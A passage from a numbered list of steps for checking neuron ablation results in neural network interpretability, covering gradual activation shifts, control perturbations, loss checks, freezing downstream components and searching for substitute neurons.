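4. Move the activation towards each baseline in small steps. This can rule out damage that begins only at values the neuron never normally takes.

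5. Make changes of equal length with other neurons in the layer. If their effects are much smaller, this rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would do the same damage.

6. Check the loss or accuracy as well as the KL divergence. A rise in loss or a fall in accuracy rules out a neuron that affects the predictions without improving them.

7. If the effect is small, find the later components that change most after the ablation. Hold them and the normalisation divisors at their original values, then ablate the neuron again. If the effect is still small, this rules out compensation by those components. A larger effect is weaker evidence, because freezing them can create combinations of activations that the model never normally produces.

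8. With the neuron off, look for others whose ablation effects have grown, and ablate them together with it. If none has grown, this rules out a single dormant substitute among the neurons tested. It doesn't rule out several substitutes that can replace each other, so it is worth repeating the test with random groups of other neurons turned off.
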